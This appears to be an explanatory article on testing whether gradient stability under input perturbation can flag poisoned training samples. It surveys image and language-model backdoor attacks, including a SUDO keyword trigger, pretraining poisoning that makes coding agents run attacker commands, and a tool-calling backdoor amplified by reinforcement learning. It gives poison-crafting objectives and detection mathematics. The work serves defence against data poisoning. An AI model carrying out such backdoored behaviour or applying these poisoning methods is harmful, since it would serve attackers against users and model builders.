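# Gradient stability under input perturbation as a test for poisoned training samples

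## Poisoned samples, triggers and gradients

Gradient stability under input perturbation is a proposed test for finding poisoned samples, which are training examples that an attacker has planted or altered to change what the trained model does. The defender slightly changes each sample's input and measures how much the sample's gradient changes. A gradient is a list of numbers recording how a model's error responds to small changes in something, usually the model's internal settings. The hypothesis is that the gradients of clean samples stay nearly the same, while those of samples whose hidden pattern the attacker found by optimisation change a lot. If that is right, a defender could rank a training set by instability and discard the least stable samples before training the final model. Nobody appears to have published a benchmark of exactly this test, so most of the evidence comes from experiments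 on related quantities, such as how stable a model's predictions are.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning works because model builders rarely control where their training data comes from. An attacker can post an image or a web page, which a crawler may collect and a model may then learn from. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, which makes the model give an output the attacker chose when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger.

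Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard image example in *BadNets*. They took photographs of US traffic signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto stop signs, relabelled those copies as speed-limit signs, and added them to the training set. The resulting detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 90.0% to 89.3%, too small a drop to notice. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

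Language models can be poisoned in the same way. In an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of a genuine training document, then the keyword SUDO in angle brackets, then 400 to 900 tokens (word fragments) drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. A few hundred such documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish when a prompt contained the keyword, while still writing normally otherwise. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a model as having learned a conditional instruction to do what the attacker wants when the trigger phrase appears.

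### Kinds of poisoning

The yellow square and the SUDO keyword are fixed triggers. The attacker picked them by hand, and another sticker or odd word would have worked about as well. For an optimised trigger, the attacker uses an algorithm to find the pattern that works best on a model they can experiment with. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), classes a trigger as fixed if the set of patterns the attacker searches contains only one, and as optimised if it contains more. Some of the methods it describes look for a pattern that maximises the activation of chosen neurons. Others look for one small perturbation that pushes most images towards the target class. Optimised triggers tend to overfit the model on which the attacker computed them, so they can be less effective on a different one.

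An attacker can also optimise training samples that don't contain the trigger. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) used an ordinary colourful patch as the trigger at test time but kept it out of the training data. An optimiser computed a faint alteration for each poisoned image, at most 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, so that training on the altered images would teach the network to respond to the patch. They altered 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the network then misclassified images with the patch 85% of the time. The test should catch attacks like this, so "trigger-optimised sample" has to cover any poisoned sample whose trigger or alteration was produced by an optimiser.

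The stop-sign attack is dirty-label poisoning, because the attacker changes the label. A person looking through the data would see a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Clean-label poisoning leaves a correct label in place. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term. Its poisons came from an optimiser, but clean-label poisons don't have to be optimised. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a clean-label version of the BadNets attack that stamps a fixed trigger only on images already in the target class. This version needs more poisoned samples than the original for a similar effect.

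Shafahi and colleagues' own attack has no trigger at all. The attacker picks one existing test image $t$, which nobody will ever modify, and wants the model to put it in the wrong class. Starting from a harmless image $b$ of that wrong class, the attacker searches for a poison $p$ that looks like $b$ to a person and like $t$ to the network:

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

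Here $f$ is the network's internal description of an image just before its final decision, and $\beta$ sets how closely the poison must resemble $b$. When the network trains on $p$ with its correct label, it tends to move its decision boundary so that $t$ ends up on the same side as $p$. Shafahi and colleagues tried this on a dog-versus-fish classifier, retraining only the last layer of an existing network. One poison image per target was enough to make the network misclassify all 1,099 targets, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2% on average. Networks trained from scratch are harder to attack this way, but in *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) succeeded on the large ImageNet collection by altering 0.1% of the images.

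| Attack | Change to the training sample | Label | Trigger at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Fixed sticker added | Changed | The same sticker |
| *Pick your Poison*, clean-label version | Fixed patch added | Correct | The same patch |
| Most optimised triggers in Li and colleagues | Optimised pattern added | Changed | The same pattern |
| Souri and colleagues | Faint optimised alteration | Correct | A patch absent from training |
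| Shafahi and colleagues; Geiping and colleagues | Faint optimised alteration | Correct | None |

Triggerless poisons are a useful check on the hypothesis. The test should flag them if optimisation makes gradients unstable, but miss them if the instability comes from the trigger itself.

### Poisoning in current models

Backdoor attacks work on language models as well as on older image classifiers. Hu, Hu and colleagues showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) that an attacker who gets text into a pretraining corpus can later run commands on a user's machine. They trained Qwen3 language models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, poisoned 0.1% of the text, and then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data. The backdoor survived this later training. The most effective trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's request, and the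 most effective poison was documents that stated the link between path and command as fact. At 4 billion parameters, this combination succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for poison that showed an agent running the command. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked.

This result is awkward for gradient stability. The attacker chose the trigger string by hand, so a hypothesis about optimised triggers doesn't apply to it. Hu and colleagues also conclude that a filter would need near-perfect recall to stop the attack, and that the data gives anomaly detectors few signals to use.

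Later stages of training are also exposed. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and saved models can both lead to remote code execution. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 so that they would call an outside tool controlled by the attacker. After fine-tuning, the attack worked at most 0.2% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised that to between 40% and 98% on the kind of input used in training, because the tool gave correct answers and calling it earned reward. These results measure behaviour, so they don't show whether the dormant backdoor would have been visible in the gradients. But a defender can't take a model's good behaviour partway through training as a sign that its data was clean.

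### Losses and gradients

A model is a function of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and a long list of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training means choosing the weights using a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is for a given input and label. A common loss for classifiers is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right label. This loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1.

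As an example, a toy model multiplies the input $x$ by a weight $a$ to get an intermediate value $h$, then multiplies $h$ by a weight $w$ to get its prediction. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the label. If $x = 1$, $a = 2$, $w = 3$ and the label is 5, then $h = 2$, the prediction is 6, and the loss is 1. Raising $w$ by 0.001 changes the prediction to 6.002 and the loss to about 1.004. The loss rises by about four times the change in $w$, and 4 is the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$. The derivative with respect to $a$, found the same way, is 6. The gradient with respect to the weights $(a, w)$ is therefore the vector (6, 4), which has a direction and a length.

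This is the **parameter gradient**, and training runs on it. At each step the training program averages the parameter gradients of a batch of samples and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss. A sample affects the model at that step only through its parameter gradient, so attackers have good reason to care about it. Geiping and colleagues reasoned that they could not slip the target image into the training set with a wrong label, but could alter other images until their combined parameter gradient pointed the way that mislabelled image's gradient would have pointed. Writing $g_{\text{target}}$ for the gradient they wanted and $g_i$ for the gradient of the $i$-th altered image, they minimised

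$$1 - \cos\Big(g_{\text{target}},\; \sum_i g_i\Big)$$

which is zero when the two directions coincide. Souri and colleagues used the same idea, with the gradient of patched images as the thing to imitate. Each step of this optimisation requires the attacker to work out how the parameter gradient moves as the pixels move, and that is the very sensitivity the stability test would measure. It does not follow that the finished poison is unusually sensitive, only that the attacker made use of whatever sensitivity was there.

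The **input gradient** is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. In the toy model it is 12. For an image it has one number per pixel and colour channel, and shows which small changes to the image would raise the loss fastest. Attackers use these derivatives to decide how to alter an image. Defenders have used them too. *Poison as a Cure (2019)* reports that the input gradients of poisoned samples share a common direction that those of clean samples mostly lack, and uses this difference to separate the two groups.

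The hidden layers sit between input and output, and their values (the $h$ of the toy model) are called activations. The **activation gradient** is the derivative of the loss, or of the model's score for a class, with respect to those values; in the toy model it is 6. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023) takes the derivative of the score for the sample's labelled class, averages it over positions in the image, and compares its direction with that of a known clean sample. Like *Poison as a Cure*, it uses gradients without perturbing the input.

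The parameter gradient is the most natural choice for the stability test, since it is what the sample contributes to training. But a defender could run the test on any of these gradients, and a result for one may not hold for another. In the toy model, changing the input from 1 to 1.1 increases the parameter gradient by 76% without changing its direction, and increases the input gradient by 60%.

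### The defender's position

Li and colleagues describe three ways someone can end up with a backdoored model: training on other people's data, paying someone else to do the training, or downloading a finished model. The stability test addresses the first case, in which the attacker can change only the dataset. The defender controls everything else, including the choice of model, and can delete samples. But the defender does not know what the trigger looks like, which output it produces, or how many poisoned samples there are (possibly none).

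The stability test needs a model to compute gradients, and this scoring model is a weak point. The obvious way to get one is to train it on the suspect data, but then it may have learned the backdoor. Yuan and colleagues do this on purpose, because the pattern they look for appears only in a model that has learned the backdoor. It could make the stability test less reliable, though. A model that has learned the backdoor fits the poisoned samples well, so their loss is small and their gradients may be tiny. If the toy model had predicted exactly 5, all its gradients would have been zero, and the change from even a trivial nudge would have looked enormous by comparison. The defender could instead train the model on trusted data, but there is seldom enough of it to produce a good model.

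Many detection methods assume the defender has a few verified clean samples. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the defender has ten per class. A stability test could use such samples to estimate how much the gradient of a clean sample normally changes under perturbation. The number of clean samples a defender needs is an open question. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks (2025)* gives guarantees for a detection test but no lower bound on the clean data required.

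### Measuring success

Suppose a training set holds 10,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, and a test flags 80 of the poisoned samples along with 495 clean ones. The test's **recall**, the share of poisoned samples it flags, is 80%. Its **false positive rate**, the share of clean samples it flags, is 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Its **precision**, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, is 80 out of 575, or about 14%. (*Delta-Influence (2024)*, a method for tracing and removing the effects of poisons, uses the same definitions but calls recall the true positive rate.) Low precision is a practical problem because someone has to discard or inspect every flagged sample. The language models Zhang used to audit for the tool-calling backdoor had a precision of 4.5%.

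All of these figures depend on the defender's flagging threshold, except **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned sample gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The **attack success rate** is the share of triggered test inputs on which the trained model gives the output the attacker wanted. It measures the attack rather than the detector, and it need not fall in proportion as the detector's recall rises. Souri and colleagues reached 85% with 500 poisoned images and about 50% with 100, so a filter that removed four of every five poisons could leave much of the backdoor working.

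## What gradient stability is and how to measure it

In the toy model, changing the input from 1 to 1.1 made the parameter gradient 76% longer but didn't change its direction. A defender who compares gradient directions would therefore rate the sample as fully stable, while one who compares lengths would rate it as very unstable. So the test needs a definition of stability before anyone can run it. The literature has several candidates, most of them developed for purposes unrelated to poisoning.

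### The scores

The calculation always starts with a scoring model whose weights are fixed and a sample with input $x$ and label $y$. We choose a gradient and compute it for that sample to get $g$. We then draw $K$ small random perturbations $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_K$, add each one to $x$, keep the label, and compute the gradient again, writing $g_k$ for the gradient at $x + \delta_k$.

**Direction.** The mean cosine similarity is

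$$S_{\text{dir}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos(g, g_k)$$

Gradient stability equals 1 if the perturbations never change the gradient's direction, and is near 0 if the perturbed gradients are almost at right angles to the original. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) published this formula in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* for input gradients under uniform noise, averaged over a whole dataset. They were studying adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to raise its loss, and wanted to know why a faster version of it sometimes suddenly fails.

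**Length.** The cosine doesn't depend on how long the gradients are, so a defender who cares about length needs a separate score:

$$S_{\text{len}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\big|\,\|g_k\| - \|g\|\,\big|}{\|g\|}$$

The relative change of the whole vector, $\|g_k - g\| / \|g\|$, increases when the gradient's direction or length changes. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) used this ratio for input gradients to check whether its smoother networks had steadier gradients than ordinary ones.

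**Variance.** With $\bar g$ for the average of the perturbed gradients,

$$V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \|g_k - \bar g\|^2$$

This measure is absolute, meaning it is not divided by the size of the original gradient. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes a per-pixel version called VarGrad, which is used to map the pixels that matter to a prediction. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, used a similar measure, the mean squared distance from the original gradient $g$ instead of from the average.

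All four papers use derivatives with respect to the input. Their definitions apply unchanged to parameter gradients, but the published results for input gradients don't carry over.

### The link to second derivatives

A gradient is a function of the input, so it has a derivative of its own. Write $J$ for the matrix whose entry in row $i$, column $j$ records how fast the $i$-th number in the gradient changes as the $j$-th number in the input changes. For a small perturbation,

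$$g(x + \delta) \approx g(x) + J\delta$$

If $g$ is the input gradient, $J$ is the input Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss $L$ with respect to the input. Its entries are the input curvature. If $g$ is the parameter gradient, $J$ is the mixed derivative $\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L$, where $\theta$ is the weights. It has one row per weight and one column per input number. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses this second form of the approximation. In the toy model the mixed derivative is (42, 28), so a change of 0.1 in the input should add (4.2, 2.8) to the gradient (6, 4), an increase of 70%. The true increase was 76%, which differs because the approximation treats a curved function as straight.

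Now suppose the perturbation is Gaussian noise, with each entry independent, mean zero and variance $s^2$. The expected squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta^\top J^\top J \delta\big] = \mathrm{tr}\big(J^\top J\; \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]\big) = s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(J^\top J) = s^2 \|J\|_F^2$$

where $\|J\|_F^2$, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squares of all entries of $J$. The only property of the noise that the derivation uses is $\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top] = s^2 I$, so other kinds of independent noise work too. Moving every pixel up or down by $h$ at random gives $h^2\|J\|_F^2$, and uniform noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon^2\|J\|_F^2/3$. For input gradients, $\|H\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian. Garg and colleagues chose it over the plain sum because upward curvature in one direction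 would otherwise cancel downward curvature in another.

The variance $V$ gives nearly the same result, because noise that averages zero leaves the average gradient close to $g$. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) proves more generally that, with enough noisy copies, VarGrad depends on the second and higher derivatives of the model's class score and not on the gradient itself. A sample can therefore have a large gradient and zero variance, or the reverse.

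For the cosine, the published result is newer. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, proved that if the input moves a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction $v$, then

$$1 - \cos(g, g') \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hv)_{\perp g}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

Here $g'$ is the gradient after the move and $(Hv)_{\perp g}$ is the part of $Hv$ perpendicular to $g$. The part of $Hv$ along $g$ changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so it drops out. The same algebra works for parameter gradients with $J$ in place of $H$. A tiny gradient makes the denominator small, so even a slight change can turn it and give the sample a low cosine where the loss is almost flat.

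There is a complication with real networks, most of which contain ReLU units. A ReLU passes its input on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Such a network is made of straight pieces joined at kinks, and the scores it gives to the classes have a second derivative of zero almost everywhere. What curvature the loss does have comes from the last step, the softmax, which turns those scores into probabilities. Srinivas and colleagues split the Hessian of the loss along these lines. In full it is

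$$H = G^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)G \;+\; \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\,\nabla_x^2 f_c$$

where $f_c$ is the score for class $c$, $G$ holds the gradients of those scores with respect to the input, $p$ holds the probabilities, and $y_c$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. In a ReLU network the sum on the right is zero except at the kinks. But a perturbation of any real size can cross kinks, and each crossing changes the gradient abruptly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced this in a one-layer network with four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplified noise, so faint noise switched on many units that had been off, and the mean cosine was 0.08. When they set that single filter to zero, it rose to 0.71. Comparing gradients at two actual points picks up these jumps, while an exact second derivative at one point misses them.

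### A worked example of curvature

In one example, the loss depends on two input numbers, has input gradient (1, 0.2), and curves only in the second coordinate. We perturb that coordinate by +0.1 and by −0.1.

With a curvature of 0.1, the gradient becomes (1, 0.21) and (1, 0.19). Both cosines with the original exceed 0.9999, and the length changes by about 0.2%. With a curvature of 8, the gradient becomes (1, 1) and (1, −0.6). The cosines are 0.83 and 0.74, and the vector moves by 78% of its original length. The small-step formula gives a cosine of 0.70, but the true average is 0.79, so a step of 0.1 is too large for the formula to be accurate at this curvature, though still small enough to tell the two cases apart.

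If the defender had perturbed only the first coordinate, the gradient would not have changed at all, no matter how sharply the loss curved in the second. The direction of the perturbation matters much more for images. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and random noise has, on average, only 1/3,072 of its squared length in any one direction. If the loss curves sharply in just one direction, random noise will change the gradient about 1/55 as much as a step of the same length in that direction would.

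One remedy is to choose the perturbation's direction. Teymourian and colleagues step along the sign of the input gradient, as a simple attack on the image would. This method also has a weakness: if the gradient is an eigenvector of the Hessian, a step along the gradient changes its length but not its direction.

### A worked example of confidence

The other example uses a two-class linear model with the logistic loss, for which Koh and Liang give the gradient. A sample's margin $m$ is positive if the model classifies it correctly, and larger the more confident the model is. The parameter gradient is

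$$\nabla_\theta L = -\sigma(-m)\,y\,x, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

with labels $y$ of +1 or −1. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. Suppose a perturbation lowers the margin by 0.5, and ignore the small change in $x$ itself.

| Margin | Factor before | Factor after | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 1.5 | 0.119 | 0.182 | 0.063 | 53% |
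| 8 → 7.5 | 0.000335 | 0.000553 | 0.000217 | 65% |
| −8 → −8.5 | 0.99966 | 0.99980 | 0.00013 | 0.01% |

In the top two rows, the confident sample is about 290 times more stable than the hesitant one in absolute terms, but slightly less stable in relative terms. The two samples differ only in how well the model fits them, and dividing by the size of the gradient reverses their ranking. The cosine is exactly 1 for every possible sample, because the input gradient of this model always points along the weight vector.

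The bottom row is a sample the model gets confidently wrong. Its gradient is large and barely changes on any of the measures. A dirty-label poison, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, could easily be in this position if the scoring model learned from trusted data, because the label would contradict the model's confident prediction. The row shows that an obviously bad sample can have an extremely stable gradient, but it doesn't predict what the test would find in deep networks, which have other sources of curvature.

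The confidence effect is large in practice. On a standard ResNet-18, a common 18-layer classifier, Srinivas and colleagues found that gradient norms and Hessian norms were both more than ten times larger on test images than on training images. Dividing the Hessian norm by the gradient norm reduced the difference to about 2.5%. This matters to a defender who sets a threshold using verified clean samples. If the scoring model has trained on the suspect samples but not the verified ones, almost the whole suspect set, including the poisons, will look stable on an absolute score. The defender has to either add the verified samples to the training set or use a relative score.

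Relative scores are still unreliable for near-zero gradients, such as those of poisons the scoring model has learned to fit. Srinivas and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator, which keeps the scores finite but also determines how high they are for these samples.

### The algorithm and its cost

1. Choose a scoring model and freeze its weights. Turn off dropout, random cropping and anything else that varies between runs, so that the perturbation is the only cause of change.
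2. For each training sample, compute the gradient $g$ at the original input.
3. Draw $K$ perturbations from the same distribution for every sample, and compute each $g_k$ with the original label.
4. Calculate the score from $g$ and the $g_k$.
5. If there are several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), repeat at each one and average.
6. Rank the samples and flag those past a threshold.

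This takes $K+1$ gradient computations per sample and checkpoint. With $K = 10$, scoring 50,000 images at one checkpoint takes 550,000 gradient computations, about the same work as 11 passes of training. Garg and colleagues trained their CIFAR models for 300 passes, so scoring them once would add relatively little computation. But they computed their score after every pass and averaged the results, which takes about eleven times as much computation as the training. For ImageNet they scored only every fourth pass.

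Parameter gradients are harder to compute and store than input gradients. Training software normally returns one gradient averaged over a batch, but the defender needs a separate one for each sample. Each of these is as large as the model, which is 16 gigabytes for 4 billion weights at 32-bit precision. Writing out $J$ in full is impractical because it has over 30 billion entries for ResNet-18 and CIFAR images.

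Privacy researchers study the same matrix, because an eavesdropper who sees a gradient can recover the input more easily if the gradient responds strongly to it. *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients* (2021) uses gradient sensitivity to measure leakage without assuming a particular attack. *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions* (2023) gives a way to multiply by the matrix without building it. The dot product of the parameter gradient with a fixed vector $u$ is a single number, and its derivative with respect to the input is $J^\top u$. If $u$ is random with unit variance in each entry, the average of $\|J^\top u\|^2$ is exactly $\|J\|_F^2$, so a few draws of $u$ give an estimate of the expected squared change without adding noise to the input. Because this method uses an exact derivative at one point, it has the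 same problem with ReLU kinks.

### Choosing the gradient and layer

A result from Koh and Liang gives a more exact reason to prefer the parameter gradient. They show that if someone replaces one of $n$ training inputs $x$ with $x + \delta$ and retrains, the final weights move by approximately

$$-\frac{1}{n} H_\theta^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta L(x+\delta) - \nabla_\theta L(x)\big)$$

where $H_\theta$ is the Hessian of the average loss with respect to the weights. The difference in brackets is what the stability test measures. An unstable parameter gradient thus belongs to a sample whose exact pixels matter to the finished model, which is at least close to what a defender would want to know. The derivation assumes a loss with a single minimum and a model that has reached it. Koh and Liang found that the approximation remains useful when neither is true. The argument for the input gradient is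 mostly convenience: it is small, it is easy to compute in batches, and nearly all the published measurements use it.

With parameter gradients, the defender must also decide which layers to include. Using the whole model lets the layers with the longest gradients dominate the score. Using only the last layer is tempting, and some filters do something similar. *GradSentry* (2026), a filter for the data used to fine-tune language models, reads just the gradient of the output matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for each possible next word. It perturbs nothing. For a stability test of an image classifier, the last layer has a drawback that follows from a line of algebra. Its gradient is the product of the prediction error $p - y$ and the activations $h$ that enter the layer, so the cosine splits into two factors:

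$$\cos(g, g') = \cos(p - y,\; p' - y)\,\cdot\,\cos(h, h')$$

These are the stability of the prediction error and of the features. A defender who tests only this layer is measuring output stability and feature stability, and could measure both with less computation by skipping the gradients.

### Choosing the checkpoint

Garg and colleagues tracked average input curvature during training on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes. On the training samples, curvature rose until the network began to overfit, around the twentieth pass through the data, and then fell. The confidence effect explains the fall. Once the network classifies every training sample correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more certain. The softmax then saturates, so a small perturbation hardly changes the probabilities or the gradients. On images outside the training set, curvature kept rising until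 training ended.

A defender who scores only the final model would therefore be using it at its least informative. Garg and colleagues average over the whole of training. They checked their scores against a memorisation score that other researchers had obtained by training thousands of models with some samples left out, and the two lists had a cosine similarity of 0.82 on CIFAR-100. A single checkpoint from just before overfitting began matched about as well as the full average, so a defender on a budget could use one from around then. (Another family of methods keeps the input fixed and measures how its gradient varies from checkpoint to checkpoint, which is a different quantity.)

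This may not work for every kind of model. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied image generators and found that input curvature averaged over the training set tracked memorisation during training. However, the curvature for an individual image did not reflect how many copies of that image were in the data, which matters because a poison filter needs informative scores for individual samples.

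### Choosing the perturbation

Published noise levels differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and none of the settings below was chosen with poisons in mind. Garg and colleagues move each pixel up or down by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one brightness level, and use ten perturbations. They chose that size because it agreed best with the memorisation scores. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) uses the same settings and reports that its results held for sizes from 0.001 to 0.1 and for 5, 10 or 20 perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion use uniform noise of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which averages noisy gradients to make clearer saliency maps, recommends noise of 10% to 20% and finds little visible improvement beyond 50 copies.

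The size of the noise matters for poisons in a way it doesn't for memorisation. Souri and colleagues computed faint alterations of up to 16 brightness levels. Noise of a quarter of a level leaves such an alteration intact, so the test measures how the gradient behaves very close to the poison. Noise of 25 levels or more may mask the alteration, and then the test measures how the gradient behaves when the sample no longer works as a poison. Both experiments are reasonable, but we can infer little about one from the other, so a paper that reports "robustness to noise" without the noise level is close to useless here.

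The noise must be large enough to avoid rounding error but small enough that the second derivatives still describe how the gradient changes. Srinivas and colleagues measured an average normalised curvature of 271 for their standard network on CIFAR-100 test images. At that curvature, a perturbation of total length 0.001 in the worst direction could change the gradient by roughly 27% of its length. At 0.01, the same estimate gives 271%, which is no longer a small change. Random noise changes the gradient less than this worst case, for the reason given above.

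Text can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can. One option is to add noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts tokens. All the mathematics above then applies, though the noisy embeddings don't correspond to real words. The alternative is to delete words, swap in synonyms or paraphrase. Koh and Liang point out that their formula using the difference of two gradients holds for changes of any size, including discrete ones, so the score is still well defined for these edits, although $J\delta$ no longer approximates it.

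Word edits cause two practical problems. First, an edit might delete the trigger, such as the SUDO keyword. The gradient would then probably change a lot for reasons unrelated to local curvature, which could make the test work better, but it would no longer measure only local curvature. Second, in the embedding layer, only the tokens present in the text receive any gradient, so replacing a word moves part of the gradient to another row and lowers the cosine similarity for both clean and poisoned text. Leaving that layer out of the comparison avoids this.

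### Quantities that are easy to confuse with it

Output stability is the property most similar to gradient stability, and much of the evidence on poisons concerns it. For a small perturbation, the loss changes by about $g \cdot \delta$, which depends on the slope, while the gradient changes by $J\delta$, which depends on the curvature. A steep linear function therefore has unstable outputs but a constant input gradient. In the logistic example, by contrast, the confident sample's prediction hardly changes but its gradient changes by 65%. So an experiment showing that poisoned inputs keep their predicted class under noise doesn't establish whether their gradients are stable.

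Flatness in weight space describes how the loss behaves as the weights change. The second derivatives of the loss with respect to inputs and weights can be arranged in one matrix. The input-input block controls the stability of the input gradient, the weight-input block controls the stability of the parameter gradient, and the weight-weight block describes flatness. Garg and colleagues note that many people have studied the weight-weight block because of its supposed connection with how well models generalise, but far fewer have studied curvature with respect to the data. Papers in both areas say "curvature" or "Hessian" without qualification, so readers need to check which block is meant.

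Papers also use similar names for comparisons between different samples. Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018), in *Gradient Similarity*, compare a test input with training data to catch adversarial inputs. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) compares the gradients of poisons with those of clean samples, using the cosine between them and the ratio of their lengths. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), "gradient cosine similarity" means the cosine between one sample's gradient and the overall direction in which training has moved the weights. All of these measure agreement without perturbing the sample. A poison's gradient could point the opposite way from every clean gradient and still be stable under perturbation.

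### The effect of the scoring model

The same images can have stable gradients under one model and unstable gradients under another. The clearest measurements of this come from Durgule's *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026). Durgule trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes. One network was trained on ordinary images, and two were trained adversarially, with alterations of up to 0.1 and 0.2 per pixel respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. Durgule then attacked each network on 3,000 test images that it classified correctly, taking 20 small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and recorded the cosine between the input gradients at successive steps.

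At the first step, the network trained at 0.1 had a mean cosine of 0.758, with a standard deviation of 0.208 across images. The network trained at 0.2 had a mean of 0.198 and a standard deviation of 0.300. A cosine of 0.5 would be suspiciously low for the first network and rather high for the second, even though both had the same architecture and type of data, and no samples were poisoned. A threshold calculated for one scoring model therefore cannot be used for another.

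The network with less stable gradients was harder to fool. Under attacks of up to 0.2, it classified 68.2% of test images correctly, compared with 8.4% for the other network. In this study, then, the network with more stable outputs had less stable gradients. The study tested one small architecture on one dataset, and its perturbations came from the attack instead of being random, so its figures won't transfer to a noise-based test. The means also don't show whether the same images ranked lowest in stability under both networks. That matters more to a defender than the average does, because a stability filter needs only the ranking.

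Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a change at least as big within a single training run. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one-step adversarial training. Around the 23rd pass through the data, the mean cosine on test images fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass. Accuracy under a strong attack fell from 40.1% to zero at the same time, so in this case unstable gradients did coincide with fragile outputs. Teymourian and colleagues saw similar collapses and use the falling cosine as an early warning. In one of their runs, it began to drop about 50 batches before the accuracies on weak and strong attacks visibly diverged. At a checkpoint from just after such a collapse, nearly every sample would have an unstable gradient.

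A defender can avoid those unusual training methods, but it is harder to avoid the influence of the suspect data itself. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, studied "unlearnable" images, which carry faint optimised alterations meant to make a training set worthless to anyone who copies it. A ResNet-18 trained on their altered version of CIFAR-10 classified 12.8% of clean test images correctly, compared with 92.1% after training on the originals. They found that such data makes deep networks behave more like linear models, even when it is produced by earlier methods that were not designed to have that effect. The gradients of a more linear model change less under perturbation, so here optimised alterations make the scoring model more stable, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis needs. However, the effect may require a large share of the dataset to be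 altered. Liu and colleagues also found that altering only part of the data does little harm to test accuracy, and a typical backdoor attack alters about 1% of it.

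## Why optimising a trigger might make gradients unstable

The hypothesis rests on an intuitive argument. An attacker who optimises a poison wants an image that looks almost the same as the original but has a very different effect on training. That seems possible only where a small change to the image causes a large change in the gradient, and in such places a defender's small change ought to cause a large one too. Written out, the argument has four premises:

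1. Optimisation places a poisoned sample at a finely tuned point, so that moving it slightly spoils it.
2. The loss curves sharply around that point.
3. Sharp curvature appears as a change in the gradient when a defender slightly perturbs the input.
4. The loss does not curve as sharply around clean samples.

The test needs all four to be true. None is absurd, but much of the evidence is about the wrong kind of curvature, or curvature around the wrong samples.

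### Finely tuned points

Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) come closest to stating the hypothesis in print, writing in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* that "slightly perturbing the poisons considerably changes their gradient". They were explaining why their defence, which adds noise to every training image, should stop the poisons from working, rather than proposing a detector.

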